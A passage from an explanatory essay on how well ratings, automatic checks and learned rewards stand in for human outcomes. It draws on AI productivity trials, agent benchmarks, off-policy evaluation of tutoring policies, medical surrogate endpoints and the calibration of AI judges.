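Universities use similar ratings to compare teachers. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, combined studies of courses in which several teachers taught separate groups of students who all took the same exam. Earlier reviews had found that groups with better-rated teachers tended to do better in the exam. Uttl and colleagues found that this relation came mostly from small studies, and they found no significant correlation when they analysed all the studies.

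That result is based on class averages, so noise in individual students' ratings can explain less of it than it could if the correlation were across students. Teachers of the same course may not differ much in how well they teach, which would weaken the correlation even if students were good judges. Either way, a department that promoted its best-rated teachers would have little reason to expect better exam results.

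Experienced workers make similar mistakes about their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had shortened their tasks by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer than tasks without it.

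The 119 minutes are also self-reported, since the programmers recorded their own time on each task. They could apparently keep a reasonable record of their time but could not judge how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (predicted and recorded times correlated at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it), but still got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

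The slowdown itself is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. METR, which ran the trial, started a second one with newer tools in August 2025 and published results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new participants, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

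METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the trial measured. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people AI was likely to help most. METR still warns that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

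In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, the answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. Value and speed can differ, because people may use AI to make things they would otherwise not have made. But to answer either question, people have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, which they cannot observe, so the survey can't show whether they have become better judges since the first trial.

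Students in the Turkish school trial also made this kind of error. Those with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam than the control group but did not think they had.

### What only the person can report

A rating that fails to predict a measured outcome may still accurately report something else that matters. In the brain-stimulation trial, a sensor could record a patient's tremor, but only the patient could say how the treatment felt. Similarly, if an agent treats a customer with contempt before giving her a refund, the shop's database does not record the mistreatment.

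Automatic checks can almost completely miss how people experience an interaction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in the Amazon study. Afterwards, the participants rated how much effort the agent's questions took, how smoothly the exchange went and whether they would use the agent again, among other things. The ratings had nearly the same distribution whether the conversation passed or failed the automatic check. Training an agent on that check would therefore give it almost no reward for saving people effort.

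Programmers may like AI tools that don't save them time because the tools make work less effortful. Some participants in Becker and colleagues' trial said that working with AI was less of a strain. In the second trial, one programmer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. If people would rather spend two easy hours on a task than 100 hard minutes, a study that measures only speed will undervalue the tool. But the programmers in the first trial also mistakenly thought AI made them faster, which may be part of why they liked it. To find out, researchers would have to show them their recorded times and ask them again.

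Trust is harder to count as a benefit in itself. A person knows best whether she trusts an agent, but not whether the agent deserves that trust. A customer who trusted the agent in the T-shirt conversation would have been less likely to check his orders and catch the mistake.

Raters asked about respect and effort separately may not judge them separately. In the Amazon study, raters scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return. They distinguished between these to some extent, giving an average of 5.26 for respect but 3.88 for satisfaction. Yet the correlations between the five scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, and Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the scores as roughly one overall impression that the exchange felt good. If so, a high score for respect may partly reflect a cheerful tone or a clear explanation. None of the five scores had a correlation with success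 stronger than 0.17 in either direction.

### Which measure is wrong?

The Amazon study's 150 conversations fall into four groups.

| | Panel satisfied | Panel not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 17 | 47 | 64 |
| Check failed | 23 | 63 | 86 |
| Total | 40 | 110 | 150 |

If both measures count as 1 or 0, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{17 \times 63 - 47 \times 23}{\sqrt{64 \times 86 \times 40 \times 110}} = -0.002$$

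Swapping the table's rows and columns doesn't change the correlation, so the correlation can't show whether the check or the panel was wrong. If the check was always right about whether the customer got what he needed, the panel misjudged 70 conversations, of which 23 were failures and 47 were successes. If the panel was always right, the check misjudged the same 70. Both might also be wrong some of the time, or each might be right about a different thing. The table's four numbers are the same in every case, so telling these cases apart requires looking at the conversations.

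When a person is satisfied but the check fails, the person may have overlooked a mistake, as with the T-shirts, or the check may have been too rigid. In one PersonaCUABench run, the original task named three businesses, but the simulated user asked only for a nearby gym. The agent found a suitable gym and satisfied the user, yet it failed every requirement because the gym was not one of the three.

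When an agent passes the check but the person is dissatisfied, the check and the person's rating may both be correct. A customer may ask for a refund that company policy forbids, and an agent that politely refuses has done its job even though the customer doesn't get the refund. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent passed the check in 81 per cent of the conversations where participants said that policy had prevented the task. In other cases, the check requires too little. In PersonaCUABench, 26 per cent of the simulated users' ratings were 3 or lower even when agents met every requirement of the task.

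Zhou and colleagues' participants disagreed with the check in both directions. They judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Unlike the Amazon raters, they had talked to the agent themselves and answered a direct question about whether it had completed the task. The interface also showed some of the agent's intermediate steps. Their verdicts are therefore harder to dismiss as feelings, and later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. But the participants were role-playing and had no real order or flight to look up later, so some of the successes they reported may have been failures they could not see.

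Examining the disagreements can settle at least some of them. In PersonaCUABench, 40 per cent of the action runs that scored lower than the original request (138 runs) were ones where the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, and the checker wrongly marked them as failures. Li and colleagues could tell because they had the user's requests and the final state of the website, as well as the score and the rating.

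## Estimating human outcomes and testing a reward as a proxy

A tutoring team has to decide before the course what to record, because it can't find out afterward how many hints a student took or what the student could have done alone. With good records, the team can estimate the exam gains a new tutor would produce and test whether the tutor's points are a safe basis for choosing between tutors.

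### Logs and a random sample of unaided tests

The easiest improvement is to log the hints, attempts and time that each problem took, and whether the tutor showed the solution. In the ASSISTments studies, records like these predicted exam scores better than right-or-wrong marks alone. The statistics tutor already collected most of this data. Of its 140 features, 11 describe hints, 29 describe time and 57 describe the student's performance.

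The log should also include the tutor's probability of choosing each action, because many methods for evaluating a new policy on old data require it. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct these probabilities afterwards and warns that this can bias its estimates.

When a system chooses actions at random, the probability of each action is easy to know. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) analysed 23.8 million tutoring records in which the system had randomly assigned help from 43,000 items written by experts. The policies that most improved students' next attempt at a problem differed from those that most improved their ability, which a team logging only the next attempt would have missed.

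Even with good logs, the team still needs to test students without help. Testing a sample is enough, but the team should draw it at random because volunteers may differ from other students.

Good logs make each of these tests more informative. Suppose $N$ students use a tutor and a random $n$ of them take the exams. The team predicts everyone's gain from the logs, then corrects the average prediction by its average error among the students who took the exams. If the predictions correlate with the gains at $r$, and the gains have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the corrected average is roughly

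$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right)$$

If 200 of 2,500 students are tested and predicted scores have a correlation of 0.12 with actual scores, about the same as the statistics tutor's points, combining the predictions with the tests gives an estimate as precise as one from 203 tests alone. If better logs raised the correlation to 0.7, the estimate would be as precise as one from 364 tests. Poor predictions only waste effort here, because the random sample corrects their average error.

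### Weighting old records to judge a new tutor

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data collected under other policies. A team can use it to screen new tutors before students use them. Most such work estimates the environmental return, which may be the wrong target. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), for example, compares ways of assigning problems using a reward for balancing challenge and success well. The paper describes this reward as a proxy rather than a direct measure of long-term learning. Even a perfect estimate of the reward would not establish which policy teaches the most.

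The same methods can estimate the human return. Importance sampling gives more weight to students whom the old tutor happened to treat as the new tutor would have. If $\beta$ is the old policy, $\pi$ the new one and $G^H_i$ the exam gain of student $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}^H(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) G^H_i$$

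Suppose the old tutor chose each of its three actions with probability 1/3, and the new one would offer hints with probability 2/3. A student who got hints on both of two problems and gained 0.3 then contributes

$$\frac{2/3}{1/3} \times \frac{2/3}{1/3} \times 0.3 = 1.2$$

The estimate is right on average if the old tutor sometimes took each action that the new one would take, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the old tutor's choices and the outcome.

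An estimate that is right on average can still be useless in a small sample. If the old tutor chose at random and the new one always makes the same choice in a given state, the two agree on all 12 problems for only one student in 531,441. The first four years of the statistics course had 1,148 students, so probably none of them would count toward the estimate.

A variant called per-decision importance sampling uses more of the data. It gives each step its own reward and weights that reward only by the choices made up to that step. Of the 1,148 students, about 383 would match the new tutor's choice on the first problem, 128 on the first two, 14 on the first four, and fewer than two on the first six. The method is hard to apply here because an exam gives only one score for the whole episode.

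### Spreading the exam gain over the problems

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao and colleagues divide the final score among the steps. They first train a model that compresses the record up to each step into a short list of numbers, a code. From these codes, the model has to reproduce the states, the environmental rewards and the final human return. Steps with similar codes therefore tend to come from similar situations. A second network then reads a whole episode with its human return and assigns a part of that return, $\hat{r}^H_t$, to every step. Its settings $\theta$ maximise

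$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p_\theta\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \hat{r}^H_t = G^H_i\right) - C\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_t\right]$$

The first term pushes the network to make the discounted parts add up to the student's actual gain. Many divisions of the gain satisfy this, so the penalty $L_t$ narrows them down. It pulls $\hat{r}^H_t$ towards $(1-\gamma)$ times the human returns of the episodes that contain the steps with the most similar codes. If students in similar situations mostly went on to gain little, the step gets little credit. The constant $C$ sets the strength of the penalty.

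The two terms conflict somewhat in short episodes. If each part equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the score, the discounted parts add up to the full score only if the episode never ends. With 12 problems and $\gamma = 0.9$, they add up to 72 per cent of the score.

The last stage replaces the environmental rewards with the parts and applies a standard off-policy estimator. The environmental rewards still help shape the codes, but they don't have to correlate with the human return.

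Gao and colleagues prove that per-decision importance sampling has no more variance than weighting the whole score at the end if the average human reward is not negative at any step and the weights correlate positively with the weighted rewards. In a small example that illustrates these conditions, an old policy chooses action A or B with equal probability at each of two steps, and a new policy always chooses A. An episode with A at both steps scores 1.

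| True contributions of the two steps | Variance, whole score weighted at the end | Variance, each step weighted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and −2 | 3 | 9 |

Spreading the score helps when early steps contribute to it, makes no difference when the score depends only on the last step, and hurts when a later step undoes much of an earlier gain. The first condition may not hold in tutoring, because exam gains can be negative. Gao and colleagues suggest adding a constant to make all scores positive, but the random weights multiply that constant too, which can make both estimates noisier.

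The proof also assumes that each step's true contribution is known, but the method has to estimate it. This can introduce bias even if the parts add up perfectly, because the network uses later steps to assign credit to earlier ones. Suppose an episode scores 1 if both actions are A and 0 otherwise, and the network splits the 1 evenly between the two steps. The first step's part then depends on the second action, which its weight doesn't correct for. The estimate averages 0.75, although the new policy would always score 1. Weighting the whole score gives 1 on average.

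Learning step rewards from totals has some theoretical support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that least-squares regression on totals can recover step rewards well enough to evaluate a policy. The error bound grows with episode length, and it is larger when the data rarely contain the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. The proof also assumes that the regression can represent the true reward, which nobody can check for an outcome like learning.

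### Better rankings, but no better choice of tutor

Gao and colleagues used records from the first four years of the statistics course to estimate the average gains of the four policies that ran in the fifth year. They compared their reconstruction with two simpler ways of filling in the missing rewards. One assigns the whole exam gain to the last problem, and the other uses the tutor's points at each step and adds any remainder at the end.

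They combined each approach with four estimators: importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator, DICE and fitted Q-evaluation. The doubly robust estimator adds a learned model of future rewards to reduce noise. DICE estimates how much more or less often the new policy would reach each situation, and fitted Q-evaluation learns the long-run value of each action. The loss below is the regret as a share of the best policy's gain.

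| Estimator | Rank correlation: gain on last step | Points plus remainder | Reconstruction | Loss: gain on last step | Points plus remainder | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DICE | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

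The reconstruction gave the best ranking with every estimator, most clearly with importance sampling. But it led to a better choice only with DICE, where the standard errors are large. With importance sampling, the difference between 0.41 and 0.36 is also well within the error.

With only four policies, a high rank correlation and a large loss can easily occur together. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives a correlation of exactly 0.80, and if those two are the best and second best, the team deploys the wrong policy. A random order also reaches 0.80 or more one time in six. The tutor results are therefore weak evidence that the method ranks policies well, and no evidence that it helps to choose one.

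The results were similar in the brain-stimulation trial, which had six policies per patient. Averaged over the four patients, importance sampling with the reconstruction had a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.51 when the last step got the whole score and 0.58 for the version based on rewards. The losses were 4.5, 4 and 13 per cent, respectively. With importance sampling, the reconstruction clearly improved on the two alternatives in both measures only in the simulated picture task, where its rank correlation was 0.64 and its loss was zero.

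### HOPE and later methods

Gao and colleagues use a simpler reconstruction in *HOPE*. It fits a function that assigns a reward to each observation and action, so that the rewards in an episode add up to roughly the student's exam gain. At moments when the choice of action seems to matter a lot, it replaces that reward with the average from similar moments in the records of similar students. It then computes the estimate with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students. This adds a little bias but reduces noise.

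In the tutoring experiment, with 1,307 students over seven semesters, *HOPE* picked the best of four policies. It estimated that policy's average gain at 0.176, and the actual gain was 0.167. Eight of the nine standard methods picked a policy whose gain was 46 or 60 per cent below the best, and the ninth rated all four policies the same. A random pick would have fallen about 43 per cent short on average. If the gains were similarly spread in the other study, its 41 per cent loss with importance sampling was hardly better than chance.

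*HOPE* probably succeeded because it replaced each student's noisy gain with a smoother prediction, not because it spread the gain over the steps. It weights each student's whole episode, so if the reconstructed rewards added up exactly to the exam gain, its estimate would equal that of ordinary weighted importance sampling, which chose the wrong policy. The improvement must therefore come from the sums differing from the gains. A version that averaged over randomly chosen students also picked the best policy, which fits this explanation. A useful test would be whether predicting each student's total gain directly, without dividing it into steps, works as well.

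The standard methods were also overconfident. All eight estimated that the policy they selected would beat the expert policy by a statistically significant margin, but neither of the two policies they selected did so in the classroom (p = 0.54 and 0.84). The policy selected using *HOPE* did, though it only just reached significance (p = 0.04). A narrow interval around an off-policy estimate mostly reflects variation in the old data, so the estimate can still be far off if the method is wrong.

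Later studies have mostly used other methods. In their work on new participants, Gao and colleagues generate artificial episodes to fill gaps in the data for each group of students, and choose a policy for each new student based on that student's initial state. The health-coach study shows why groups can matter. A policy of using the coach's tools heavily had the best average reward, but it harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence in managing their health.

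Importance weights are especially hard to use with language models, because two models rarely write exactly the same reply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids them by training a model of the environment and simulating what a new agent would do in it. The estimate then depends on how accurate the simulator is. To estimate a human return, the simulator would also have to predict people's responses correctly.

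None of these methods replaces a trial. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) objects to reports that present a high estimated return as clinical improvement, because the estimate does not measure whether people can use a system, follow its advice or change their work around it. A team can still reasonably use off-policy estimates to choose two or three tutors to try with students.

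### Why a good correlate can be a bad surrogate

In medical research, a *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, such as cholesterol, that stands in for a clinical outcome, such as a heart attack, so that a trial can finish sooner.

Hormone replacement therapy shows how a proxy can fail. It improves women's cholesterol levels, and better cholesterol is associated with less heart disease, so many doctors expected the therapy to protect the heart. In a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, it increased the number of cardiac events. Cholesterol predicts heart disease in the general population, but a drug can also affect the heart in ways that cholesterol doesn't reflect.

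The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, sets out formally. A trial that tests whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment $Z$ affects the true outcome $T$, it affects the surrogate $S$, and the outcome depends on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the demanding one:

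$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must not improve our prediction of the outcome. For a tutor's points, students with the same number of points must have the same distribution of exam gains whichever tutor they had. The condition fails if one tutor's students earn their points without help and another's earn them with hints that give away the answer.

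Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that a proxy can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group of a trial and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which group did better. Suppose students' exam marks are always ten times their points under an old tutor, and 30 less than ten times their points under a new one. The correlation between points and marks is 1 under both tutors. If students average 5 points with the old tutor and 7 with the new one, average points rise but the average exam mark falls from 50 to 40.

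Prentice's fourth condition is too strict for many practical uses. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Measurement noise alone can violate it. If points measure learning imperfectly, students with the better tutor will still tend to have learned more than students with equal points and the worse tutor. Yet the average points might rank the two tutors correctly.

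Passing the test does not guarantee that a surrogate is reliable either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For a tutor, prior knowledge is one such cause. A surrogate can also pass for one treatment and fail for another. For example, points can track learning when classes differ in how they are taught, but not when they differ in how much students copy.

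Early results can also be a poor guide to later ones. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites earlier work in which frequent health reminders could make people more active at first but less active later, or make them drop out. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) estimates long-term results by combining the whole early record, rather than a single early score, with older data that include the long-term outcome. This method still assumes that the early record captures what matters for the later result.

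### Testing predictions against later experiments

The most direct way to test a proxy for choosing between policies is to check whether differences in the proxy predict differences in the outcome across many experiments. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI assistant at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, applied it to new versions of the assistant on a fixed set of conversations, and converted the scores into predicted changes in engagement. They fixed the formula in advance, then compared its predictions with the results of later randomised experiments.

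Across 113 comparisons from eight experiments, the formula made 75 definite predictions. Of these, 58 matched one of the 68 significant effects, and the other 17 were for comparisons where the experiment found no clear effect. The formula missed ten significant effects but never predicted the wrong direction. The classifier's raw score made 72 predictions, and only 24 were right. In 31 cases, it predicted a rise where engagement fell, or the reverse.

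The raw score had done much better before, predicting the wrong direction in only eight of 286 mostly earlier comparisons. Its later errors came from comparisons between models of different capability, where all 22 of its definite predictions in the first experiments after the freeze were backwards. The full formula got these right mainly because it also took into account which model belonged to the higher tier.

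Between models of the same tier, the formula's advantage was small and may be due to chance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of effects it found, was 66.7 per cent, against 63.0 for the raw score. Teams need the most help with same-tier comparisons, since across tiers they often already know which model is more capable. The outcome also measures engagement rather than benefit, so a user who returns because the first answer didn't work counts as a success.

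### Calibrating a cheap judge

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues propose a routine for teams that can't run an experiment for every change. An AI judge scores conversations between an agent and simulated customers. The team compares these scores with a more trustworthy measure, in this case checks of the shop's or airline's database, and then relies on the judge only for the kinds of decision where the two measures agreed.

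The judge in the supervisor role ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the task reward did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1 per cent of the time. For the 87 closer pairs, it preferred the worse one 31 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 12 to 50 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance).

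In some of those 31 per cent, the checks may be wrong rather than the judge. Each strong agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the checks will sometimes put two close agents in the wrong order. Close agents also differ by less than 10 points, so choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by less than that. That loss may be acceptable for one decision, but a team that makes many small changes could incur it several times.

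Attempts to repair the judge failed. Reweighting the types of simulated customer to match human ratings raised the judge's correlation with the task reward from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but the correlation was 0.68 on customer types left out of the fitting. Averaging four judges left the error on close pairs at 31 per cent, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.

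Letting the judge abstain when the gap between two agents was within the judge's noise reduced the error on the remaining close pairs to 14.8 per cent, but only 31 to 49 per cent of close pairs remained. With so few pairs, the true improvement is uncertain, and the team still needs another way to decide the pairs on which the judge abstained.

In this routine, a free check that each conversation reached its end can run after every change. It catches agents that break off early, but these cases made up only 3.5 per cent of the 25 agents' 1,485 failures. The judge costs about 60 cents per decision and is used for coarse comparisons. The full comparison with the task reward runs again when the judge, the simulated customers or the range of agents changes, or when two candidates are too close for the judge to tell apart. Bodhwani and colleagues prefer these triggers to a fixed schedule.

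They also advise using a judge from a different company when setting a pass mark. Relative to a GPT-5.5 judge, a Claude judge rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than it rated other agents. The researchers interpret this as bias in the Claude judge towards its own model family. But the same gap would appear if the GPT-5.5 judge underrated Claude agents, so the comparison doesn't establish which judge is biased.

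A tutoring team could use the same routine with exam gains as the trusted measure. It should question the role the task reward plays, because the database checks behind that reward are also a coarse proxy.

### A checklist before relying on a reward

1. Which human outcome should the reward stand in for? The team should name it before calculating any correlation, and decide who will measure it, when, and with what help allowed. For the statistics tutor, this could be an unaided exam a month after the course. If students' satisfaction also matters, it needs its own measure.

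2. At which level will the team use the reward? To find students who are falling behind, it needs a correlation across students. To choose a tutor, it needs to know how differences in average points relate to differences in average gains, and how much it would lose by picking the tutor with the most points.

3. Over what range of policies does the evidence hold? The test should include pairs as close as those the team will have to decide between, and report them separately from the easy pairs. It should also include tutors that earn points in different ways, such as one that gives hints freely and one that rarely does.

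4. Did the team measure the relation before or after optimisation? Evidence from ordinary teaching doesn't cover a tutor trained to collect points. The team should give unaided exams to students of the trained tutor as well, and keep those results out of the training reward.

5. When will the team measure again? Good triggers are a new model, a new kind of hint, a different group of students, a change in the grading rule, or points that rise unusually fast. Students can also start using an outside AI tool without any change to the tutor, so a small random sample should take the unaided exam every term.
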